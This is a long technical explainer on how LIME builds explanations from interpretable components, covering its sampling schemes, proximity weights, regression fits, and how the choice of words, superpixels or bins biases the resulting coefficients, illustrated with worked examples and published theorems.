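# How LIME samples from interpretable components, and how the choice of components biases its explanations

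## What is LIME, and what are its interpretable components?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. A user supplies one input, such as an email or a photograph, and access to the model, and LIME returns a short list of the parts of that input that raised or lowered the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which became one of the most widely used tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited the 2016 paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

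LIME treats the model as a black box, a function f that it can query but not look inside. It needs only the number that f returns for each input, such as the probability that a message is about atheism, so the same procedure works on a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network.

### A simple model that need only hold nearby

A model with millions of parameters has no short description that is true for every input. But Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that, close to one particular input, even a complicated model may behave roughly like a simple one that a person can read. This simple model is called the surrogate and is usually a weighted sum. It has to match the black box only on inputs similar to the one being explained, a requirement they call local fidelity. To build the surrogate, LIME switches parts of the input off at random, records the black box's outputs, and fits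 the weighted sum to them. Each part gets one weight, its coefficient, which the user sees as that part's importance.

The LIME paper's first example is a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu before acting on the prediction.

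A second example is closer to how people use LIME. 20 Newsgroups is a collection of messages from internet discussion groups. The three researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, to tell its messages about Christianity from its messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted a lot.

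Held-out accuracy could not reveal the fault, because the held-out messages came from the same newsgroups and shared the same quirks. To test the classifier on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. It scored 57.3% on these pages, where guessing would score about 50%. They trained a second version after removing many of the words that do not generalise. This version scored 69.0% on the web pages but 88.6% on the newsgroup test set, where the first had scored 94.0%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning mostly chose the better one after seeing explanations of a few messages from each. They also did well with a cruder explainer that deletes the most influential words one after another. The experiment is therefore better evidence for explanations in general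 than for LIME in particular, though workers did better with LIME.

The shortcut came from the dataset, not just from one algorithm. The blog post *LIME* describes a random forest of 500 trees with 92.4% test accuracy on the same task. The word "Posting", part of the email header, appears in 21.6% of that model's training examples, only two of which are in the Christianity class.

The newsgroups case is a somewhat favourable one for LIME, because the fault lay in individual words, which were also the support vector machine's input and the components of the explanation. Suppose a classifier had relied on the length of a message instead. Deleting any word shortens the message a little, so the explanation would probably have spread small weights over all the words, and a reader would have had no way to recognise length as the cause.

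### Why the surrogate does not use the model's own features

Most models compute with quantities that correspond much less closely to what people read than in that example. Many text models represent a word as an embedding, a long list of numbers learned from data that are individually meaningless to a reader. An image classifier takes three colour values for every pixel. A weighted sum of such quantities would be simple in form but wouldn't help a reader understand the prediction.

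Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, therefore argued for "representation flexibility", meaning that the explanation may use different features from the model. They demonstrated this by giving the sentence "This is not bad." to two sentiment classifiers. One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was an LSTM (a neural network that reads text in sequence) on sentence embeddings. LIME explained both in terms of the sentence's four words, so a reader could compare the two explanations. For the LSTM, "not" and "bad" both received positive weights because their combination produced the positive prediction, though neither word is positive alone.

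The original LIME paper states that the choice of interpretable components limits what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", the presence or absence of particular image regions can't explain the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

### Components, masks and the way back to an input

The items of that vocabulary are interpretable components. A component is a part or property of one input that LIME can switch on or off, such as a word, an image region or a range of values. "Interpretable artefact" is another name for the same thing, and an unlucky one, because "artefact" in machine learning more often means a spurious by-product of how somebody collected the data. Ribeiro and colleagues use the word in both ways. In one experiment they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood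 in snow and no husky did. The link between wolves and snow is an artefact in the common sense. An image region that happens to show snow is a component, and it would be one whether or not the classifier had learned anything silly about it. (The explanations worked in this case too: the number of graduate students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3 of 27 after they saw them.)

Write x for the original input and suppose that it has d components. Its binary version x′ is a row of d ones, since every component is present in the original. A mask z is any row of d zeros and ones and says which components stay on. Black boxes do not accept masks, so LIME also needs a rule h that turns a mask back into an input of the ordinary kind. The components and the rule h together make up the component space, which the literature mostly calls the "interpretable representation". The surrogate,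 for which Ribeiro and colleagues write g, has access only to the mask, while the black box receives only the rebuilt input:

$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_d z_d \;\approx\; f(h(x, z))$$

Here β₁ to β_d are the coefficients and β₀ is a constant.

Components are easiest to see in text. The sentence "This is not bad." has four components, one per word. The mask (1, 1, 0, 1) removes the third word, "not", so h returns "This is bad."

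For images the components are usually superpixels, groups of similar and mostly adjoining pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write the rule pixel by pixel. If pixel u lies in superpixel j, its value in the altered image is

$$z_j\, x_u + (1 - z_j)\, \bar{x}_u$$

where x̄ is the replacement, the image from which LIME takes the pixels of any superpixel that is off. With the mean colour as replacement, a superpixel of two grey pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.6 becomes, when off, two pixels of brightness 0.4. One of their illustrations divides a picture into 72 superpixels, so that 72 zeros and ones stand in for the whole image.

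Tables are harder to convert into interpretable components than text or images. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, take a numerical column in which the input has the value 70 and cut its range at 40 and 80. The component is then "between 40 and 80". Any row with a value in that range has a 1 for this component, and any other row has a 0, so the surrogate cannot distinguish a value of 0 from a value of 100. Converting a 1 or 0 back into a number is also ambiguous, because each stands for many values, and the software has to draw one at random. With text and images, each mask gives exactly one altered input once somebody has fixed the division and the replacement.

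### Who chooses the components

In principle, the user, who knows the subject and the audience, chooses the components. Sokol and Flach point out that the component space determines which question the explanation answers. In practice, they argue, people tend to take the component space as given or reuse an earlier one without much thought about whether it suits the problem, so the choices that came with the first explainers still dominate. Their examples are splitting text at spaces, segmenting images by edges and dividing tabular data into quantile bins.

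The documentation of the public LIME package describes its default settings. The default text rule splits at every run of non-word characters, including punctuation as well as spaces, which differs slightly from the usual description. The image entries below follow Garreau and Mardaoui. Quickshift, the default segmenter, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position.

| Data | Default component | What switching it off does | What the user can change |
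|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Each distinct word, however often it occurs | Deletes every occurrence of the word | The splitting rule; whether each position counts separately |
| Images | Each quickshift superpixel | Paints the region in its own mean colour | The segmentation function; the replacement colour |
| Tables, numerical columns | The quartile range that contains the input's value | Puts in a value from another range | Deciles, entropy-based bins or custom bins |
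| Tables, categorical columns | The input's own category | Puts in another category | How the user groups the categories beforehand |

Other software makes similar choices for the user. According to R Documentation's *lime*, the R version also cuts numerical columns into four quantile bins and splits text into units with a default tokenizer. Xplique, a Python library with its own implementation, also uses quickshift, and its documentation warns that the quality of the explanation depends heavily on the map from input to components. The same page shows how users can replace the default with a custom map.

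### Component bias and sampling noise

Sokol and Flach warn that a poor choice of bins, text units or segments can bias an explanation. LIME explanations of the same prediction may differ for two distinct reasons.

One reason is that LIME randomly picks only some of the possible masks, so the coefficients differ from run to run. Gruber's *LIME and Sampling* describes how large these differences can be and how they undermine trust in the result. More samples reduce this sampling noise. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for images, given a fixed division into superpixels and a fixed replacement, the coefficients settle around definite limiting values as the number of samples grows.

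Those limits still depend on how the input is divided into components. This systematic dependence of the explanation on the chosen components is called component bias, and no number of samples removes it. For example, let the black box f return 1 if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise, and let the input again be "This is not bad." With the four words as components, there are only 16 masks. A least-squares fit to all 16, weighted equally, gives "not" and "bad" a coefficient of 1/2 each and the other two words 0. If "not bad" is a single component instead, there are 8 masks, and the same fit gives the phrase a coefficient of 1. Both fits use every mask, so neither has any sampling noise. The explanation changes from two moderately important words to one decisive phrase because the components changed, while the black box and the sentence stayed the same.

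"Bias" here does not assume a true set of coefficients that the reported ones deviate from. For the toy model, most people would probably prefer the phrase as a component, but someone who wants to know whether "bad" matters at all needs the single words as components.

The survey by Knab and colleagues makes a similar distinction, listing variation between repeated runs among LIME's stability problems and inadequate feature representations among the causes of poor fidelity, meaning a surrogate that does not match the black box well. In practice, changes in the components can also cause variation between runs. According to the LIME documentation, the image explainer draws a new random seed for the segmentation algorithm unless the user sets one, so two runs on the same photograph may use different superpixels. With the seed fixed, repeated runs measure only sampling noise. Close agreement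 across ten runs then shows that the user has drawn enough samples, but not that the components were well chosen.

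## How does LIME generate samples and fit an explanation?

LIME explains one prediction in six steps. It repeats the first four steps for each of N samples, then does the last two once.

1. Draw a mask z at random.
2. Rebuild an ordinary input from the mask with the rule h.
3. Query the black box f on the rebuilt input and record the output.
4. Compute a proximity weight, which is larger the closer the mask is to the original's row of ones.
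5. Fit the surrogate to the N masks and outputs, letting samples with larger weights count for more.
6. Show the user the components with the largest coefficients.

When a model has several classes, LIME explains each one separately, with f as the probability of that class. One set of queries is enough for all of them, because every query returns the probabilities of all classes.

LIME's random masks switch off many components at once, so they can pick up components that matter only in combination. A simpler method would switch off one component at a time and record how far the prediction falls. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a similar method, a greedy procedure that repeatedly removes the word that contributes most. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, limiting each prediction to at most 10 words so that they knew which words an explanation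 should find. With 15,000 samples per explanation, LIME found more than 90% of those words on average for both kinds of model. The greedy procedure found fewer, and did especially badly on the trees, because changing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output. The components in this experiment were the same words that the models used as inputs, so it tests the sampling and the fit under the best possible choice of components.

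LIME spends most of its computing time querying the model. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

### What the fit minimises

The LIME paper defines the explanation of an input x as the surrogate g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

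$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g), \qquad g \in G$$

G is the family of surrogates on offer, such as weighted sums or small decision trees. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly g matches f near x, where the proximity weight π decides what counts as near. Ω measures how complicated g is. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues use the weighted squared loss, which in terms of masks is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i \,\bigl(f(h(x, z_i)) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

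D_i is the distance between sample i and the original, and σ is the bandwidth. A sample at distance zero has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

The paper's Ω sets a hard limit on length by being zero if g uses at most K components and infinite if it uses more. Solving this exactly would mean comparing every set of K components, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 components from 60. The paper therefore uses an approximation called K-Lasso. Lasso regression adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which forces many to exactly zero. Under a very heavy penalty all of them are zero, and as the penalty is reduced, components enter the model more or less in order of usefulness. K-Lasso selects K components this way and then fits ordinary weighted least squares to those K, so the penalty influences which components appear but does not shrink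 their final coefficients.

Most people who run LIME use a different version from this one. In the public package's source code (copy hosted on uithub), Lasso is only an option. By default, the code first chooses components in one of two ways, depending on how many the user asks for. For six or fewer, it adds them one at a time, each time taking the one that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. The default for text is ten words. For images, the default limit is 100,000 components, so in practice the code keeps every superpixel.

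The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i \bigl(f(h(x, z_i)) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \beta_j^2, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients but sets none of them to zero. With 1,000 image samples of typical weight, the shrinkage is roughly 1%, and Garreau and Mardaoui set the penalty λ to zero in their analysis for a similar reason. The penalty starts to matter when there are few samples or nearly all of them have tiny weights.

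When displaying an image explanation, the package by default highlights only the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, so a region that counted strongly against the class is not highlighted unless the user asks for it.

### How the samplers differ

The algorithm in the paper leaves the sampling to a single line, "sample around x′". The text explains that LIME first draws how many components to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones. The public code follows this scheme for text, with a small change. It draws the number of words to delete, from 1 up to all d of them, and then picks that many words at random. For images it does something different, flipping a fair coin for each superpixel. (For tables it draws new values for the columns and sets the mask according to which of them still match the original.)

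The defaults in the table come from the uithub copy, and the LIME documentation confirms the sample sizes, the distance and the ridge regression.

| | 2016 paper | Public code, images | Public code, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a mask | How many components to keep, then which | One fair coin flip per superpixel | How many words to delete, then which |
| Number of samples | 15,000 in the simulated experiments | 1,000 | 5,000 |
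| Distance | Cosine for text, Euclidean for images | Cosine | Cosine |
| Choosing components | K-Lasso | Keeps all | Ten largest coefficients |
| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 1 |

In both versions of the code, the first sample is the unaltered input. For text, it is the only unaltered sample, because every other sample is missing at least one word.

The two samplers produce very different neighbourhoods. With coin flips, every mask is equally likely, and the great majority of masks have about half their components off, so the great majority of samples do too. When the code draws the number of deletions first, lightly edited texts are as common as heavily edited ones.

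### How wide the neighbourhood is

The cosine distance between a mask and the row of ones has a simple form. If s of the d components are off, it is 1 − √(1 − s/d). The code's kernel has an extra factor of 2 compared with the paper's, so with the default bandwidth of 0.25 for images the proximity weight is

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\bigr)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

With half the components off, this is exp(−(1 − √0.5)²/0.125), or about 0.50. Other values are:

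| Share of components off | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity weight | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

The documented default bandwidth for text is 25, but the text code multiplies distances by 100 before applying the kernel. This is equivalent to a bandwidth of 0.25 on the original distances, so the weights in the table also hold for text. The effect of a bandwidth depends on the distance it is used with. The survey by Knab and colleagues describes the standard kernel with Euclidean distance, and with a bandwidth of 0.25, that formula would give a sample with a single component off a weight of about one ten-millionth.

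In a photograph with 60 superpixels, coin flips switch off 30 on average, and about 95% of samples have between 23 and 37 off. The weights of these samples range from 0.69 down to 0.31, so the kernel weights them similarly. The chance that a sample has six or fewer superpixels off is about one in 20 billion. In a default run of 1,000 samples, the only one that closely resembles the photograph is the photograph itself, and the coefficients depend almost entirely on samples with about half their superpixels off.

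Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a diagram in which some samples lie close to the original and have large weights, while others lie far away and have small ones. The diagram represents the text sampler fairly well, since a tenth of the samples from a text of 60 different words lack six words or fewer. It represents the image sampler poorly, because that sampler draws practically no samples near the original. After weighting, the average text sample lacks about 30% of the words, whereas the average image sample lacks about 49% of the superpixels.

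Lowering the bandwidth to make an explanation more local only reweights the samples LIME has already drawn. At a bandwidth of 0.05, an image with half its components hidden gets a weight of about 4 in 100 million. Even the least altered of 1,000 coin-flip samples would get very little weight, and the ridge penalty would then push all the coefficients towards zero. The user would also have to change the sampler to draw samples closer to the original image.

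The documentation of eli5, a Python library with its own implementation of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. This can happen because the same component can raise the prediction when almost all the other components are present and lower it when about half of them are removed.

The weight also depends on the division into components because, as Garreau and Mardaoui point out, the formula uses only the number of components that are off. Turning off a superpixel that covers most of the sky affects the weight as much as turning off one that covers a dog's eye, even though the two altered pictures differ from the original by very different amounts. Whoever chooses the superpixels therefore also decides, usually unintentionally, which pictures count as near the original.

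### A worked example: "not bad film"

Let the input be the three words "not bad film", with one component per word, and let f be the probability that a review is positive. Suppose that "film" has no effect on f and that f depends on the first two words as follows.

| | "bad" on | "bad" off |
|---|---|---|
| **"not" on** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **"not" off** | 0.1 | 0.5 |

There are eight masks. If each one occurs once and all have equal weight, least squares has a simple solution: the coefficient of a component is the mean of f over the masks where it is on, minus the mean over the masks where it is off. For the three words this gives

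$$\beta_{\text{not}} = \frac{0.8 + 0.3}{2} - \frac{0.1 + 0.5}{2} = 0.25$$

$$\beta_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.8 + 0.1}{2} - \frac{0.3 + 0.5}{2} = 0.05$$

$$\beta_{\text{film}} = 0$$

The constant is 0.275, so for the full sentence the surrogate gives 0.275 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.575, where f gives 0.8.

Deleting "bad" from the sentence lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.3, although its small coefficient suggests that it hardly matters. The coefficient is small because it averages two large effects of opposite sign. "Bad" raises the prediction by 0.5 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. A weighted sum has only one coefficient per word, so it can't show that the effect of "bad" depends on "not".

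The usual advice for reading the coefficients is to subtract those of the removed words from the prediction. A post stored with the code on uithub does this for the newsgroups classifier. The probability of atheism is 0.57, the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, and removing both words gives a prediction close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. In "not bad film", the same method predicts 0.75 when "bad" is deleted, but the true value is 0.3. When both "not" and "bad" are deleted, it predicts 0.8 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.5, which is exactly right. This is because when f depends on only two words and all masks count equally, the two coefficients always add up to the difference between having both words and having neither. Removing two words together can therefore confirm an explanation that is badly wrong about each of them, and it would be a better check to remove them separately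 too.

Equal weights make the arithmetic easy, but LIME does not use them. The next table gives the coefficients that the same sentence would settle at, as the number of samples grows, under the two default samplers with the default proximity weights. (The figures leave out the ridge penalty, which is negligible here. The second row applies the image sampler to words, purely for comparison.)

| Sampling and weighting | "not" | "bad" | "film" | Surrogate for the full sentence |
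|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mask once, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.575 |
| Coin flips, default weights | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Text sampler, default weights | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.16 | 0.50 |

All three rows use the same black box, sentence and components. In the second row, masks close to the full sentence get more weight. Both words matter a lot in those masks, so "bad" rises from 0.05 to 0.29 and the surrogate comes closer to the true 0.8.

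The last row is stranger, since "film" gets a clearly negative coefficient although f ignores it. This happens because the text sampler always deletes at least one word. Apart from the single unaltered sample, "not" and "bad" can occur together only when "film" is missing, so the regression associates the highest output, 0.8, with the absence of "film" and gives the word a negative coefficient. In a long text, "not" and "bad" survive together alongside many different selections of the other words, so the false coefficient of any one of those words should be smaller. Some of this effect is likely in very short sentences, which tutorials tend to use.

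### Random seeds and the number of samples

The coefficients in that table are limits for very large samples, so the differences between them don't come from sampling noise. A real run uses 1,000 or 5,000 samples, so its coefficients also include noise.

The size of this noise is easy to work out for the equal-weights case. The surrogate misses f by 0.225 at every one of the eight masks, sometimes above and sometimes below. If LIME draws N masks by coin flips, the standard error of each coefficient, meaning its typical deviation from the limit, is about

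$$\frac{2 \times 0.225}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The noise is 0.045 for 100 samples, 0.014 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 5,000. The coefficient of "bad" would have the wrong sign, negative, in roughly one run in eight with 100 samples, but only very rarely with 1,000. Halving the noise takes four times as many queries.

The 0.225 in the formula comes from the surrogate's errors, since it predicts too high for some masks and too low for others. The black box here always gives the same output for the same text, so the randomness comes only from which masks LIME draws, and the draw matters only because of these errors. If f were exactly a weighted sum of the components, the errors would be zero, and any sufficiently varied set of masks would give the same coefficients. An unstable explanation can therefore be a sign that the components, or the weighted sum, suit the model badly.

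The LIME paper describes the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the proximity weights reduce the influence of distant samples. This argument is weak for the public image explainer, because nearly all its samples are distant and have similar weights. The published evidence on repeated runs is mixed. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times, with 1,000 samples each, on an artificial model that checks whether certain pixels of a handwritten digit are bright. The coefficients were close to the limits that their theory predicts.

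Results on real image classifiers are less reassuring. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied how much seven explanation methods, including LIME, depend on settings that users choose arbitrarily or leave to chance. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that four neural networks all classified correctly. Two of the networks were ordinary, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were versions trained to resist small malicious changes to the pixels. In the lead example, ResNet-50 labels a photograph "match stick" with probability 0.535. Re-running LIME with a different random seed and otherwise default settings produced visibly different maps of the important regions, which a viewer could interpret differently.

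Bansal and colleagues also found that this sensitivity does not show up in accuracy scores averaged over a whole dataset, a common way to report the quality of explanations. The average can stay the same while individual maps change, and a user with one photograph sees only one map. Across the methods in the study, explanations of the two specially trained networks changed less with the settings than those of the ordinary networks. Stability on one model is therefore only weak evidence of stability on another, and a user should repeat the check for each new model. The networks are old, but the image explainer's defaults in the public code still include 1,000 samples and a random seed.

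Theory gives little help in choosing N. Garreau and Mardaoui's proof that the coefficients settle comes with a number of samples that is enough to guarantee a given precision. Leaving out constants, and for a black box whose output is a probability, it is

$$N \gtrsim \frac{d^7 \, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2} \, \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

Here ν is the bandwidth, ε the accepted error in the coefficients, and η the accepted chance of exceeding it. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The two authors acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the bandwidth is small. The number of samples it gives would certainly be enough, but their experiment with 1,000 samples suggests that far fewer will often do.

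It is easier to measure the sampling noise, by running LIME several times and comparing the coefficients, than to derive it. With the public image explainer, fixing the segmentation seed keeps the superpixels the same between runs, and raising N from 1,000 to 4,000 should then roughly halve the noise. If two components keep swapping places at 1,000 samples and stop at 4,000, the cause was noise. But even with a million samples, the surrogate for "not bad film", with equal weights, would still give 0.575 for a sentence that f scores at 0.8, and "bad" would still have a coefficient of 0.05.

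## How does the division into components enter the coefficients?

Garreau and Mardaoui derived general formulas for the limits that image LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. The formulas show where the division into components enters, and for simple black boxes a reader can use them to predict by hand how redrawing the boundaries will change an explanation.

### The limit and what it depends on

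By their theorem, a run with enough samples almost certainly gives coefficients within any chosen margin of these limits. The theorem assumes that the black box's output is bounded, as any probability is, and that the fit has no ridge penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Explaining the Explainer*, for tables and linear black boxes, and the proof for images follows the same plan.

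The limits depend on the black box, the input, the components, the replacement and the bandwidth. For component j the limit is

$$\beta_j = a\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + b\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + c \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f]$$

f is the black box's output on the altered image, π is the proximity weight, and 𝔼 is the average over all masks, each equally likely. The constants a, b and c depend only on the bandwidth and d, the number of components.

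The content of the components affects the coefficients only through the black box f. A mask such as (1, 0, 1) is the same row of numbers under any division into three parts, but the image LIME builds from it depends on the division. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the same solution as a fixed weighted sum of the black box's outputs on all 2^d masks. Moving a boundary without changing the number of components therefore changes the images but not the weights in that sum. Adding or removing a component changes the weights as well.

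The coefficients are weighted sums of outputs, so if a black box is the sum of two simpler ones, its explanation is the sum of their explanations.

How quickly a real run approaches the limit depends heavily on the proximity weight. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports two runs on the same image, each with 16,384 samples, whose explanations had an overlap score below 0.4, where 1 means identical. The paper traces this instability to tiny weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. Those weights come from the Euclidean kernel described earlier, not the cosine distance in the public package. The result is therefore a serious warning for software that uses the Euclidean kernel, but it probably has little bearing on the package's defaults.

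### Deriving the formula for a wide neighbourhood

The limit becomes much simpler when the bandwidth is so wide that every sample has equal weight. The constants a, b and c then tend to −2, 4 and 0. Deriving the result directly from least squares is just as easy.

Suppose that a fair coin decides whether each component is on. Write u_j = z_j − ½, which is ½ when component j is on and −½ when it is off. The average of u_j is 0, the average of its square is ¼, and for two different components the average of the product u_j u_k is 0, because the coins are independent. Using u_j instead of z_j changes the constant of the surrogate, here called m, but none of the coefficients. Least squares minimises

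$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f - m - \sum_k \beta_k u_k\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to β_j is zero. All the terms that involve other components drop out, since their averages are 0, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[u_j f] = \tfrac{1}{4}\beta_j \quad\text{so}\quad \beta_j = 4\,\mathbb{E}[z_j f] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f]$$

Component j is on in half the masks, so 𝔼[z_j f] is half the average output over those masks. This gives Garreau and Mardaoui's formula:

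$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ on}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

The overall average lies halfway between the average with j on and the average with j off, so this is the same difference of means that gave the equal-weight coefficients of "not bad film".

Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value and use it to measure a voter's power. It is the average change in the outcome when one voter joins, over all possible groups of the others. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treated Banzhaf values as a special case of LIME's weighted fit, and Garreau and Mardaoui's formula is the same quantity under another name. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that a regression over all masks gives exactly these values, but mentions no earlier work on that regression in its general form.

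The wide-bandwidth formula also approximates the default image explainer well when there are many superpixels. With 60 superpixels, the default weights have almost the same effect as flipping slightly unfair coins that leave each component on with probability 0.51. The approximation is worse with few components. In the three-word example, "film" received a coefficient of 0.01 under coin flips and default weights, although the black box ignored it. Covert and colleagues explain that an unused component is guaranteed a coefficient of zero under the weights that produce Banzhaf values or Shapley values (another measure from game theory), but not under arbitrary weights.

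### A shape that spans several components

Garreau and Mardaoui apply their result to an artificial black box that detects a shape in a greyscale image. It returns 1 if every pixel of the shape is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the original image contains the shape and the replacement is black, the detector returns 1 only when every component that contains part of the shape is on.

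Let p be the number of those components. All of them are on in one mask out of 2^p, so the average output is 1/2^p. Among the masks where a particular one of them is already on, the detector fires in one out of 2^(p−1). Its coefficient is therefore

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^{p}}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

Any component without a piece of the shape gets 0, because switching it on or off does not change how often the detector fires.

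| Components that hold part of the shape | Coefficient of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The black box's output falls from 1 to 0 when LIME switches off every component, however the input is divided. With three or more components, though, the coefficients no longer add up to that change. The second row corresponds to the toy model that needed both "not" and "bad" as separate words.

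The coefficients do not depend on the size of the pieces. Suppose a shape of 100 pixels lies inside one superpixel, which has a coefficient of 1. If the segmenter moves the boundary so that a single pixel of the shape falls into the neighbouring superpixel, the first coefficient drops to 0.5 and the neighbour's rises from 0 to 0.5. The two regions now look equally important in the explanation, although one contains 99 pixels of the shape and the other contains one. Garreau and Mardaoui point out this halving and consider it sensible that LIME divides the importance evenly among the only components that matter. The even split is reasonable in that the detector fails without the single pixel, but it will mislead a reader who takes the coefficient as a measure of how much of the evidence a region contains.

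The halving can also change which component ranks first. Suppose the black box's output is 0.6 times a detector for a dog's face plus 0.4 times a detector for its collar. If the face and collar each lie in their own superpixel, their coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4. If a boundary runs through the face, its two halves get 0.3 each and the collar ranks first, so a user who displays only the top component would see only the collar.

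Very fine divisions can hide a shape. A shape spread over ten superpixels has ten coefficients of about 0.002, and in a default run of 1,000 random masks, only about one would contain the whole shape. No practical number of samples would reliably distinguish such coefficients from noise. Smaller superpixels locate the evidence more precisely if each piece counts by itself, but make it harder to locate if the model needs all the pieces together.

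These results assume that switching off a component destroys its part of the shape. With the default mean colour, a bright superpixel may stay above the threshold when switched off, and its coefficient is then zero even if it contains the entire shape.

### Needing every part and needing any part

Now consider a detector that fires if at least one of the p components is on. A classifier might recognise a bicycle from either wheel, for example, where the first kind of detector would need both wheels. Garreau and Mardaoui do not treat this case; what follows is a calculation from their formula. The detector fails only when all p components are off, so its average output is 1 − 1/2^p. When component j is on, it always fires. Hence

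$$\beta_j = 2\left(1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{2^{p}}\Bigr)\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

The coefficients are the same as before. With three components, each gets 0.25 whether the model's prediction requires all three or just any one of them. Covering one component of the picture completely changes the first model's prediction but has no effect on the second's.

The same thing happens beyond shape detectors. Any black box f has a partner that exchanges the roles of on and off, with output f(all on) + f(all off) − f(z flipped), where "z flipped" is the mask with every 0 and 1 swapped. Fair coins are equally likely to produce a mask and its flipped version, so the two black boxes get the same coefficients. They also give the same output for the original input, so comparing the prediction with the coefficients doesn't distinguish them either.

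For two components, the surrogate's constant is −0.25 if the model needs both and 0.25 if either is enough. But the highlighted image doesn't show the constant, and few users would know how to interpret it. It is simpler to query the black box once more with only the top component off. If the output drops sharply, the model needed that component, and if it barely changes, something else in the image was enough.

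Samples closer to the original would separate the two cases. Tan and colleagues prove that one form of proximity weight is equivalent to tossing unfair coins, which leave each component on with a probability q above one half. The coefficient is still the average output with j on minus the average with j off. If the model needs all p components, component j makes a difference only when the others are on, which gives q^(p−1). If any one is enough, it makes a difference only when the others are off, which gives (1 − q)^(p−1). For three components the figures are:

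| Chance that each component stays on | Coefficient if the model needs all three | Coefficient if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 (roughly the default, with 60 superpixels) | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Almost 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the default settings, the gap is about the size of the sampling noise. The last row amounts to removing one component at a time. It distinguishes the two models clearly, but for the second model it suggests that none of the three components matters, which is also misleading. A narrower neighbourhood is therefore not better in every respect.

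Shapley values do not resolve the ambiguity, because each of the p components would get 1/p under both kinds of detector. They come from the same regression with different weights, including infinite weights on the all-on and all-off masks. Covert and colleagues show that these infinite weights force the coefficients to add up to the full change in output, so the totals in the earlier table would all be 1.

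### Linear black boxes

The detectors are extreme cases, because their components matter only in combination. At the other extreme is a black box that is itself a weighted sum of pixels. Write w_u for its weight on pixel u. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficient of component j is then

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in j} w_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

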